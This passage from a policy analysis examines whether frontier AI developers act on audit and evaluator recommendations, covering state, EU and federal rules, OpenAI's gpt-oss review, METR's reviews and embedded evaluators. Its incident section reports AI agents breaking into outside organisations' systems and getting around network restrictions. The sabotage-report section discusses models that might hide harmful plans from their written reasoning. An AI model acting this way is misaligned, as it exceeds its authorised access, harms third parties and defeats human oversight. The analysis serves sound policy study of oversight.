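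The penalty may even be lower than the cost of an audit. If a thorough audit cost $5 million, including staff time, a developer that skipped it and paid the maximum penalty would save $4 million the first year and $2 million in each later year. Leading developers are unlikely to do this openly, because customers and legislators would notice. Reputation is therefore probably a stronger deterrent than the penalty, and it works best for duties whose breach is easy to see.

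The maximum penalty depends heavily on what counts as one violation, which the Act does not define. If a court treated each of the 110 surplus accounts as a separate violation, the maximum would be $1 million plus 109 times $3 million, or $328 million. But a court may well count one broken promise as one violation. The Act sets a daily rate for failing to file the disclosure statement, which suggests that its drafters chose not to set one for other violations.

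Private individuals cannot sue under the Act, but they keep their rights under other laws. Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. A developer sued after a disaster would find it hard to explain why it had ignored a written recommendation that would have prevented the harm. For a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, the risk of such a lawsuit may be a stronger reason to act than a $3 million penalty. The same risk gives developers a reason to prefer auditors who put less in writing. Cooley also suggests that developers review the role of legal privilege, which can keep some documents out of court.

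### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish frameworks and report incidents. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act imposes similar duties. Neither requires an independent audit. Under SB 53, developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, supports this approach but concludes that California needs a stronger system of outside assessment.

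California has since begun to regulate the auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, which are summarised on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' briefings. Under AB 1405, from 2029 only auditors registered with the state may sell audits that assess a company's compliance with California's AI rules. They may not review their own earlier work and must keep their reports for at least ten years. SB 813 creates a second, optional grade of auditor called an *independent verification organisation* (IVO), which must show the state that it has expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers do not have to hire either kind of auditor.

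AB 1405 goes further than the Illinois act on one point. Each report must state measures to fix the deficiencies it identifies, though the company has no duty to carry them out. The report must also state whether the company followed its internal safety standards and describe the limits of the audit.

Under SB 813, if someone sues a company over harm caused by its AI model, the fact that the company had an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, which gives developers a reason to have one. This clause could develop as civil rights law did, where employers' grievance procedures gradually became a defence in court. If judges treat having an audit as a sign of care, a developer would gain protection by commissioning one, even if it ignored the recommendations. If they ask what the developer did next, the clause could become one of the strongest incentives in American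 law to act on an audit. The outcome will probably depend on the first few cases.

Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26, signed nine days after the two laws, brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The state must publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027. The summary on Mondaq gives two dates for opening the register of auditors, 1 May 2027 in one place and 1 December 2027 in another. The order also gave a state agency until 16 November 2026 to advise the governor, with the help of national experts, on four stronger measures:

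- placing IVOs on site at frontier developers;
- having IVOs verify developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- a "kill switch" for frontier models that the government has verified;
- wider reporting of incidents in which a developer loses control of a model.

An auditor on site could see every week whether engineers had carried out a recommendation, which would make follow-up much easier. But the auditor would also come to depend on the company's staff for information and goodwill, as long-serving bank examiners can.

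### Europe

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those that pose a systemic risk, to evaluate the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but it does not require a yearly compliance audit. Developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they comply. The Code adds testing by independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when a developer cannot find a qualified one.

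The duty to fix a problem comes from the regulator instead of the auditor. The European Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is $600 million, 200 times the highest Illinois penalty for a single violation. However, the Commission would have to find the problem itself or learn of it from the developer's own documents, since no auditor reports to it every year. It would also have to be willing to use its powers, which the Federal Reserve was slow to do at Silicon Valley Bank.

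Certain high-risk AI systems, such as some used in medical devices, must pass a *conformity assessment*, a check against the law's requirements before the product goes on sale. If an outside body does the check and refuses a certificate, the company cannot sell the product until it has fixed the problem. Delay means lost sales, so few justified recommendations are likely to go unimplemented. For many high-risk uses, though, the company does the assessment itself. Vietnam's AI law also requires assessments, audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment, according to Cooley. Neither law requires outside approval of frontier models as such.

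### A federal bill with a duty to answer

Only one proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has a detailed procedure for what happens after the report. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026. It has two levels of audit.

The lower level covers developers that have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. They would need a yearly compliance audit under rules that closely follow the Illinois text and, like it, impose no duty to reply. The bill would improve access by letting the auditor use the developer's systems and speak to its staff as well as read its documents.

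The upper level covers developers that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. Each would have to retain a federally licensed IVO to judge whether its safety measures were adequate. Recommendations would then go through a fixed procedure.

1. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the developer and, at the same time, to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It lists deficiencies and the corrective actions needed.
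2. Within 14 days, the developer describes in writing what it has done or intends to do to carry out those actions.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether the developer's actions are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion. It also publishes a redacted copy of the original report.
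5. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time to check whether the developer has carried out the corrective actions. If the IVO finds that something the developer told the Under Secretary is no longer accurate, it has seven days to report this.

The third step improves on the European rules for platforms, under which X could give the same justification for four refusals and nobody had to rule on it. Under the bill, someone with technical knowledge would judge each answer, and the regulator would see the verdict. The public would see less than in Europe, because the bill requires developers to publish the recommendations but not their answers, so outsiders could not calculate what share of the recommendations had been implemented.

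A developer also could not close a finding by changing its framework, because the IVO judges whether safety measures are adequate as well as whether the developer kept its own promises, and the Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for frameworks. But the bill defines adequate to mean that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model's anticipated benefits are $50 billion and it has a 5% chance of causing a $500 billion disaster. The average loss is $25 billion, so the model passes. A $10 million safeguard that halved the risk would prevent an average loss of $12.5 billion, but an IVO could not call it necessary because the model would pass without it. The IVO could do so if the test were whether each further safeguard was worth its cost.

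The bill also gives auditors a reason to recommend more changes. The government could revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless the IVO had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would counteract the incentive to be lenient with a paying client, but it could also produce long lists of precautionary advice. If an IVO added 50 precautionary recommendations to 50 necessary ones, and the developer carried out 45 of the necessary ones and none of the others, the developer's implementation rate would fall from 90% to 45% with no loss of safety.

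Enforcement is weakest when a developer refuses to carry out a corrective action, because the list of violations does not include that refusal. A developer could answer on time that it intended to do very little and receive an opinion that this was inadequate. It would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day if it failed to send its answer, obstructed the IVO or misrepresented something important. A year of the maximum penalty would total $365 million, or 1.8% of revenue for a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue. If the IVO also found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model. The July *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists a penalty of up to $10 million a day for disobeying a suspension.

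If a developer's answer is inadequate but no catastrophe is imminent, the government could order more assessments but would have few ways to make the developer act. Gujarat's pollution regulator had a similar gap. It punished extreme polluters but let moderate ones go, and doubling the number of inspections achieved little. A modest daily penalty for failing to complete a corrective action by an agreed date would help fill the gap in the bill, but developers would need a way to appeal against bad advice.

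### The bill's prospects

LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and its text may still change. The July text would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers concerning audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risk, and Trahan's office said it targeted the laws of California, New York and Illinois. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan released a new summary on 19 November under which the bill would leave in place state laws that protect the public more than it does. The full text of the new version had not come out by the end of that month.

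Under the July version, Illinois's audit duty might never have taken effect. Under the November version, someone would have to decide whether a yearly compliance audit with no duty to reply protects the public more than the federal procedure does. The Illinois act already lets a developer follow a designated federal law instead, if that law requires independent audits that are at least as strict.

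Congress may not settle the matter soon. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and a bill that has not passed by then has to start again. Keith's (2026) *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* reports that none of the three speakers at a December panel was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. The bill has some support from the AI industry. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI endorsed parts of it in September, including the audits, the first time the company had supported a federal requirement of this kind.

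### Voluntary schemes

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A signatory that ignored its auditor would lose some goodwill if outsiders found out.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and colleagues, focuses more on how much an audit can prove. It calls for auditors with deep access to confidential information to verify developers' claims about safety and security and to evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. Illinois mainly requires auditors to verify developers' claims. The proposal ranks audits on four *AI Assurance Levels*, with higher levels giving outsiders more confidence in the findings. It recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier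 AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

The levels grade the auditor's evidence, so a developer that left the recommendations undone would keep its level. A top-level audit might establish almost beyond doubt that a developer had a serious weakness, and the developer could still advertise that it had undergone the most rigorous kind of audit. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise, and they want stronger incentives for companies to have audits, but these are separate from incentives to act on the results. Customers or insurers who wanted to use the levels would have to ask both how sure the auditor was and what the developer had fixed since.

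The laws and proposals differ as follows.

| | Compulsory audit | Reply to recommendations | Follow-up | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | Yearly from 2028 | Not required | Next yearly audit checks compliance again | None for ignoring advice; up to $1 million, then $3 million, for breaching the framework |
| California (SB 53, SB 813, AB 1405) | No | Not required | None required | None for ignoring advice |
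| New York (RAISE Act) | No | Not required | None required | None for ignoring advice |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | No yearly audit; the Code adds outside testing | Not required | The Commission can investigate | Up to 3% of turnover for breaching the law |
| FRONTIER bill, lower level | Yearly | Not required | Next yearly audit | None for ignoring advice; up to $1 million a day for breaching the framework |
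| FRONTIER bill, upper level | At least every six months | Within 14 days | IVO's opinion, later reports, extra assessments on order | Up to $1 million a day for not replying; none for replying inadequately |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No legal duty | No legal duty | None |

### The objections to compulsory audits

Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, told the December panel that lawmakers first have to define what an AI audit would measure and against which standards. He suggested using bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. His point applies to Illinois, whose act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", though hardly any AI audits had been done when it passed. Auditors and developers will have to work out together what those words mean.

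The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and finds little agreement about the key risks. If the tests are poor, some recommendations will be too, and a law that forced developers to carry out every recommendation would waste effort and might do harm.

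Poor tests are less of a problem for a compliance audit, because an auditor does not need a mature science to count accounts or check whether staff ran a test before a release. Its weakness is that the developer writes the standard and can change it. The upper level of the FRONTIER bill would use a standard the developer does not control, but IVOs would have to estimate the chance of disasters that have never happened, where the science is least reliable. A legislature that wants auditors to demand more than the developer has promised has to accept more disputable recommendations. This strengthens the case for letting developers refuse recommendations if they give reasons that somebody checks.

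Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. A hypothetical $5 million audit would take 1% of the revenue of the smallest developer that the Illinois act covers, and 0.025% of a $20 billion revenue. Schruers's concern about smaller businesses facing different rules in every state does not apply to a duty that starts at $500 million in revenue. A more serious objection is that audits take up the time of the few people who understand frontier model safety. Experts who are auditing a developer are unavailable to work on its safeguards, and the FRONTIER bill would need enough experts outside the industry to report on each of the largest developers at least twice a year. The bill seems to allow for a shortage, since its upper-level duty begins only a year after the government has licensed an IVO with room for a client.

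## What frontier AI developers have done with outside recommendations

No frontier developer has yet had a legally required audit. The direct evidence on what developers do with outside advice comes from reviews they invited and from a campaign group that graded them. A company that invites reviewers is probably more willing to listen than one that has to hire them, and it can usually decide which questions they examine. Developers therefore probably implement a larger share of recommendations from invited reviews than they would from compulsory audits, unless legal pressure makes up the difference.

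### OpenAI's open-weight models

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two *open-weight* models. Anyone can download the weights of such a model and retrain it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A terrorist group could, for example, retrain a copy on laboratory data to get better help with a biological weapon.

OpenAI tried this kind of retraining itself before the release. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its researchers rewarded the larger model for complying with unsafe requests. They also trained one version on web browsing and expert data about biological risks, and another on hacking challenges, to see whether either would reach "High" capability, a danger threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such tests internally, concluded that neither did.

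OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to check the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. It adopted 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent and published its reasons for refusing the other three:

- A reviewer wanted every test to use a technique that gives the model several attempts and keeps the best one. OpenAI had partly done this elsewhere and expected little from rerunning everything.
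- A reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, from its danger thresholds because it represents real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same warning.
- A reviewer wanted an estimate of how much an open model could add by answering questions that closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models had refused hardly any of the harmless stand-in questions in its tests, so the estimate would reveal little.

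Each of these reasons is specific enough for another expert to dispute, unlike the paragraph that X pasted under four of its refusals. OpenAI's decision to keep ProtocolQA also looks right. METR wanted OpenAI to test the same skill more thoroughly, so OpenAI could hardly have satisfied both reviewers. It published no reasons for leaving out the eight less urgent recommendations, although it explained its decisions to METR privately.

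METR (2025) published its own count, which covers only the 17 recommendations it made.

| Subject of METR's recommendations | Made | Implemented, according to METR |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's full abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| All | 17 | 8 |
| High urgency only | 6 | 5 |

METR understood OpenAI to be claiming that it had implemented 9 of the 17 recommendations, so the implementation rate is either 47% (8 of 17) or 53%. The difference probably comes from one urgent recommendation, to set out clear criteria for when a model counts as "High". OpenAI lists this as implemented, but METR calls it partly addressed because OpenAI published no criteria and said only that it judges each model by a "holistic process". When METR followed up, OpenAI said it had internal thresholds for biological and chemical risk,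 set in advance, but did not share them.

The recommendation to publish criteria is also the one that would have restricted OpenAI most. An earlier OpenAI model had beaten the expert scores on three of four biology tests and fallen short only on ProtocolQA. Published criteria would have let outsiders judge whether a model had crossed the threshold, a judgement that OpenAI still makes itself.

Even the number of recommendations is uncertain. METR made 17 and marked 6 as urgent, which leaves only 5 from the other two reviewers. That allows at most 11 urgent recommendations, but OpenAI counted 12, so the two organisations must have split or merged the advice differently.

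OpenAI implemented 83% of METR's urgent recommendations and 27% of the rest, whereas the invented company in section one carried out the minor items first. But urgent recommendations can still be easy to carry out. OpenAI met most of METR's urgent requests within weeks by adding training data, drawing graphs or explaining an assumption.

OpenAI had also decided in advance to consider only recommendations that concerned the tests, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. The list therefore contained almost none of the recommendations that the decision rule predicts developers will resist, such as longer delays or lower danger thresholds, but OpenAI still did not implement half of the recommendations on it.

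METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR says the approval process changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI asked it to remove a comparison with an earlier draft of the research paper. That comparison concerned the disputed criteria, so the public has less evidence about the one urgent item on which METR and OpenAI disagreed.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

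Anthropic has asked METR to review several of its *risk reports*, in which it makes its case for how dangerous its current models are. It mostly responds by revising the report instead of answering each recommendation, so nobody can calculate what share it has implemented. The reviews still show some of what Anthropic changed.

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) examined whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe, and judged the risk very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with a review by two of its own researchers and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

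Anthropic acknowledged that its staff had misunderstood one another about whether its training might have taught a model to leave harmful plans out of its written reasoning, and that this came to light only when METR asked. Researchers read that reasoning partly to catch such plans, which works only if the model has not learned to omit them. Anthropic added that working with METR had sped up some changes in its practices. This is the company's own account, but companies rarely volunteer that they made such a mistake.

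In March 2026 METR reviewed the report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, assessing both the 11 February version and a revision that Anthropic had sent it on 3 March. It published both reviews with an appendix on the differences (METR, 2026). METR expected Anthropic to bring the public report into line with the revision, and promised to update its review if the final text differed in a way that affected its opinions. This is a simple form of follow-up, because readers can compare the published report with the one METR approved.

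The revision did not address everything. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) on the February version, METR found the evidence generally clear but thought more analysis could improve some parts. Its 2026 review of the March version, which has the same title, repeats this assessment word for word.

Anthropic surveyed its staff about how they use its models, as evidence on whether AI could soon automate AI research. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, which was easy to correct. METR also recommended changes that would take more work: a larger sample, differently framed questions, more detailed answer options and reporting other kinds of evidence. It thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating it completely.

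METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), its second review of the same section, allows for the changes METR expected Anthropic to make. It drops the complaint about the presentation of evidence but keeps the recommendations on the survey. Anthropic could correct the count by editing a sentence, but it would have to question its staff again to improve the survey, so a better survey could appear only in a later report.

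Developers have also fixed weaknesses that government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, found when they tested models.

### Three editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, publishes an index about twice a year that grades AI companies and recommends improvements. Unlike METR, the institute chooses its own questions. It repeats many of them, so readers can check what happened to earlier advice. The institute also campaigns. It organised the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and its recent indexes grade companies partly on whether they endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence.

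For the index, the institute collects public documents and companies' answers to a voluntary questionnaire, and a panel of outside experts uses them to assign grades. The index is not an audit, because the panel cannot inspect a company's records and the companies never agreed to the standard or the advice.

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) listed 19 company-specific recommendations across seven companies, plus one for all of them. It described them as examples of how companies could improve their scores "with relatively modest effort". The table compares the 19 with the company summaries in the next two editions, from December 2025 and July 2026.

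| Status in the later editions | Number | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Some progress | 6 | Whistleblowing policies at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta; xAI's safety framework; more information on risk tests from xAI and Zhipu |
| Still missing, or recommended again in some form | 7 | Safety frameworks at Zhipu and DeepSeek; DeepSeek's risk tests and resistance to misuse; Meta's risk tests; Google DeepMind's outside testing and its coordination with Google's policy team |
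| Unclear | 6 | OpenAI's safety staff and nonprofit control; Anthropic's explanation of its tests; Google DeepMind's results for models without safeguards; xAI's whistleblowing policy; Meta's safety research |

The summaries do not clearly show that any company carried out a recommendation in full. xAI came close. The institute had asked it to bring its draft framework up to the level of Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and xAI published a final version. But the panel gave that version a D+, against a C+ for the other two companies. If companies carried out all six unclear recommendations, the implementation rate would be 32%, or 63% counting partial progress. Another reader might classify one or two recommendations differently.

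All the companies were advised to publish a first concrete plan, "however imperfect", for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. In December the panel found that none had a credible plan.

The Future of Life Institute's December *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave eight companies a longer list of recommendations. Fifteen of the recommendations are specific enough to check against the July *AI Safety Index* (2026).

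| Recommendation in December 2025 | Companies | Met by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Set measurable danger thresholds that lead to action | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI | 0 of 4 |
| Publish a safety framework | Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | 0 of 3 |
| Publish a whistleblowing policy | Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | 0 of 3 |
| Lobby less against state AI safety laws | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 0 of 2 |
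| Fill in the institute's questionnaire | Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | 1 of 3 |

Only one of the 15 recommendations (7%), Meta's questionnaire, counts as done, and it required the least work. The July edition does not repeat the December wording on lobbying, but its recommendation is similar: both companies should align their public-policy positions with their safety commitments.

The true rate is probably higher than 7%, because the July summaries mainly list remaining problems and may omit recommendations that companies met. The panel also changed between editions, and new members may judge the same facts differently. Some companies had reasonable grounds to refuse. The institute acknowledges that self-governance and publishing information are less customary for Chinese companies, which rely more on government rules. A company may also see the index's advice on lobbying as political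 rather than as a safety finding.

The scores support a milder version of the same conclusion. For the seven companies that appear in all three editions, the average score, out of 4.3, rose from 1.40 to 1.64 and then fell to 1.47. The institute added two indicators in 2026, on safety incidents and military use, which may have lowered some scores. Anthropic's score barely changed, going from 2.64 to 2.67 to 2.66.

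### A withdrawn promise to pause

Withdrawing a promised safeguard is different from not implementing a recommendation. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, released in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

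The condition exists because, as the theory section explains, a delay hurts a developer mainly when its rivals do not delay. Pausing alone might also make nobody safer, because the most capable models would then come from less careful companies. One objection is that a developer can nearly always point to a close competitor, so a promise with this condition may never apply when it matters.

In the July index, the institute reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the companies' voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a durable replacement.

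The panel praised Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework for its detail and its commitments to outside audits, and raised the company's grade for safety frameworks from C+ to B−. But it still recommended that Anthropic reverse the change on pauses. Around the same time, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development. However, the institute points out that a pause would take effect only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on terms that each could verify.

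Under the Illinois act, a developer can remove a possible audit finding by changing its framework, and Anthropic's rewrite of its policy would have done so. If a developer trained a new model without adequate safeguards while a rival was close behind, an auditor could report a material deviation under the old policy but not under the new one. Nothing suggests that Anthropic rewrote its policy for that purpose.

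### What developers did after the incidents of 2026

Developers have accepted much greater disruption to their work after accidents. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. After discovering that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

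In September, after another agent got around network restrictions, OpenAI paused work on its most capable models. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

The decision rule in the theory section predicted that developers would often postpone or refuse measures that delay a release. These pauses are evidence against a strong version of that prediction.

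But the companies were reacting to incidents, not to an auditor's advice, and each decided how long its pause would last and what would end it. An unusually large share of the benefits also went to the companies themselves. A developer whose agents attack other companies risks lawsuits, fines and lost customers, and it cannot safely sell a model that ignores its limits. An auditor's recommendation usually concerns harm that has not happened yet, so the developer has less reason to act.

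### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing independent evaluators into AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same.

A month later, Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access", according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may publish its assessments without prior approval, although Anthropic can remove certain information, such as customer data and some details of a model's architecture.

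UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access that Anthropic gives outside evaluators. SecureBio, at the lowest level, carries out narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without permission. METR is so far the only evaluator at the top level. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and holding early talks with Hugging Face.

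The published redaction terms would have improved on METR's 2025 review of OpenAI, because METR may now describe what kind of material a company removed and whether it agrees with the removal. But in METR's first assessment after the announcement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers had found most informative, though they wrote that they could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

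For that assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories it had announced in October, though the assessment may have started under an earlier agreement. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what is missing but cannot judge it. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. If METR based a recommendation on such material, an outsider could not tell whether Anthropic was right to refuse it.

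OpenAI's pledge has advanced more slowly. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for a first phase of embedded assessments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to act, but argues that the arrangement falls short of employee-level access. He also notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge from September. He hopes OpenAI will build on the pilot to meet the full commitment.

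By the end of November, Anthropic had substantially begun what it promised and OpenAI had partly begun. Both took about two months, faster than most of the organisations in earlier sections. The companies promised to give evaluators access, but neither has announced a duty to respond to their recommendations.

According to UA.News, Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, where regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Bank examiners can order changes, yet they knew about many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses for more than a year before it failed. METR's staff cannot order changes, but they can publish their findings, which bank examiners normally cannot do. The pressure on Anthropic therefore has to come from readers of METR's reports.

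### Who would track open findings

An embedded evaluator can notice that a recommendation hasn't been implemented, but someone inside the company has to implement it. That person would need a list of every open recommendation, with a named owner, a deadline and evidence of completion for each. The developer could give the task to its safety researchers, compliance staff or an internal audit team.

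Safety researchers understand the findings best. The model card for gpt-oss shows how well it can work to have them track a short list of recommendations, since the people who ran the tests could also revise them. But they would be judging their own work. OpenAI's list would have shown the recommendation on danger criteria as implemented, while METR considered it only partly addressed. In Australia, two departments made the same kind of error with nine of 28 recommendations. A second column with the reviewer's verdict would show managers such disagreements.

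Compliance staff check whether the company follows the law and its own policies, so they would naturally track breaches of a safety framework. They may be less interested in advice that goes beyond the framework, such as METR's recommendation to improve a staff survey. They often work closely with the company's lawyers, who may want to keep the list short in case it becomes evidence in a lawsuit.

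An internal audit team examines other departments and normally reports to the board of directors, not to the managers it checks. That makes it the most natural choice for following up on old recommendations that managers would prefer to forget. It could ask for proof that a measure works, repeat a sample of the checks, and tell the board each quarter which items are overdue. But the team would need technical staff who can tell a good safety test from a bad one, the kind of staff developers are shortest of. Having such a team also doesn't guarantee follow-up, since one of the urgent findings at Silicon Valley Bank concerned its internal audit.

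Anthropic's pilot sabotage report had a similar check on a small scale. Two employees who had not written the report reviewed it, and Anthropic published their review. But the review covered only that document, and the misunderstanding about training persisted until METR asked about it. A team that regularly compared what different departments believed might have found it earlier.

Whoever keeps the list also needs access to someone with the power to act on it. The Future of Life Institute recommends that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer, because it remains unclear which internal body could stop a release that senior management wants. It also recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, which received METR's 17 recommendations on gpt-oss. An advisory group that company leaders can overrule is still useful for small changes, but it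 offers less protection when the open recommendation is to delay a product.

Employees are the last resort if the list is wrong or nobody reads it. This is partly why the institute keeps asking for whistleblowing policies. It is also partly why the institute criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts what someone may say about the company, even though Meta's written policy had scored reasonably well. An engineer who knows that a recommendation marked "complete" is unfinished needs a safe way to tell the board or, where the law allows, the state.
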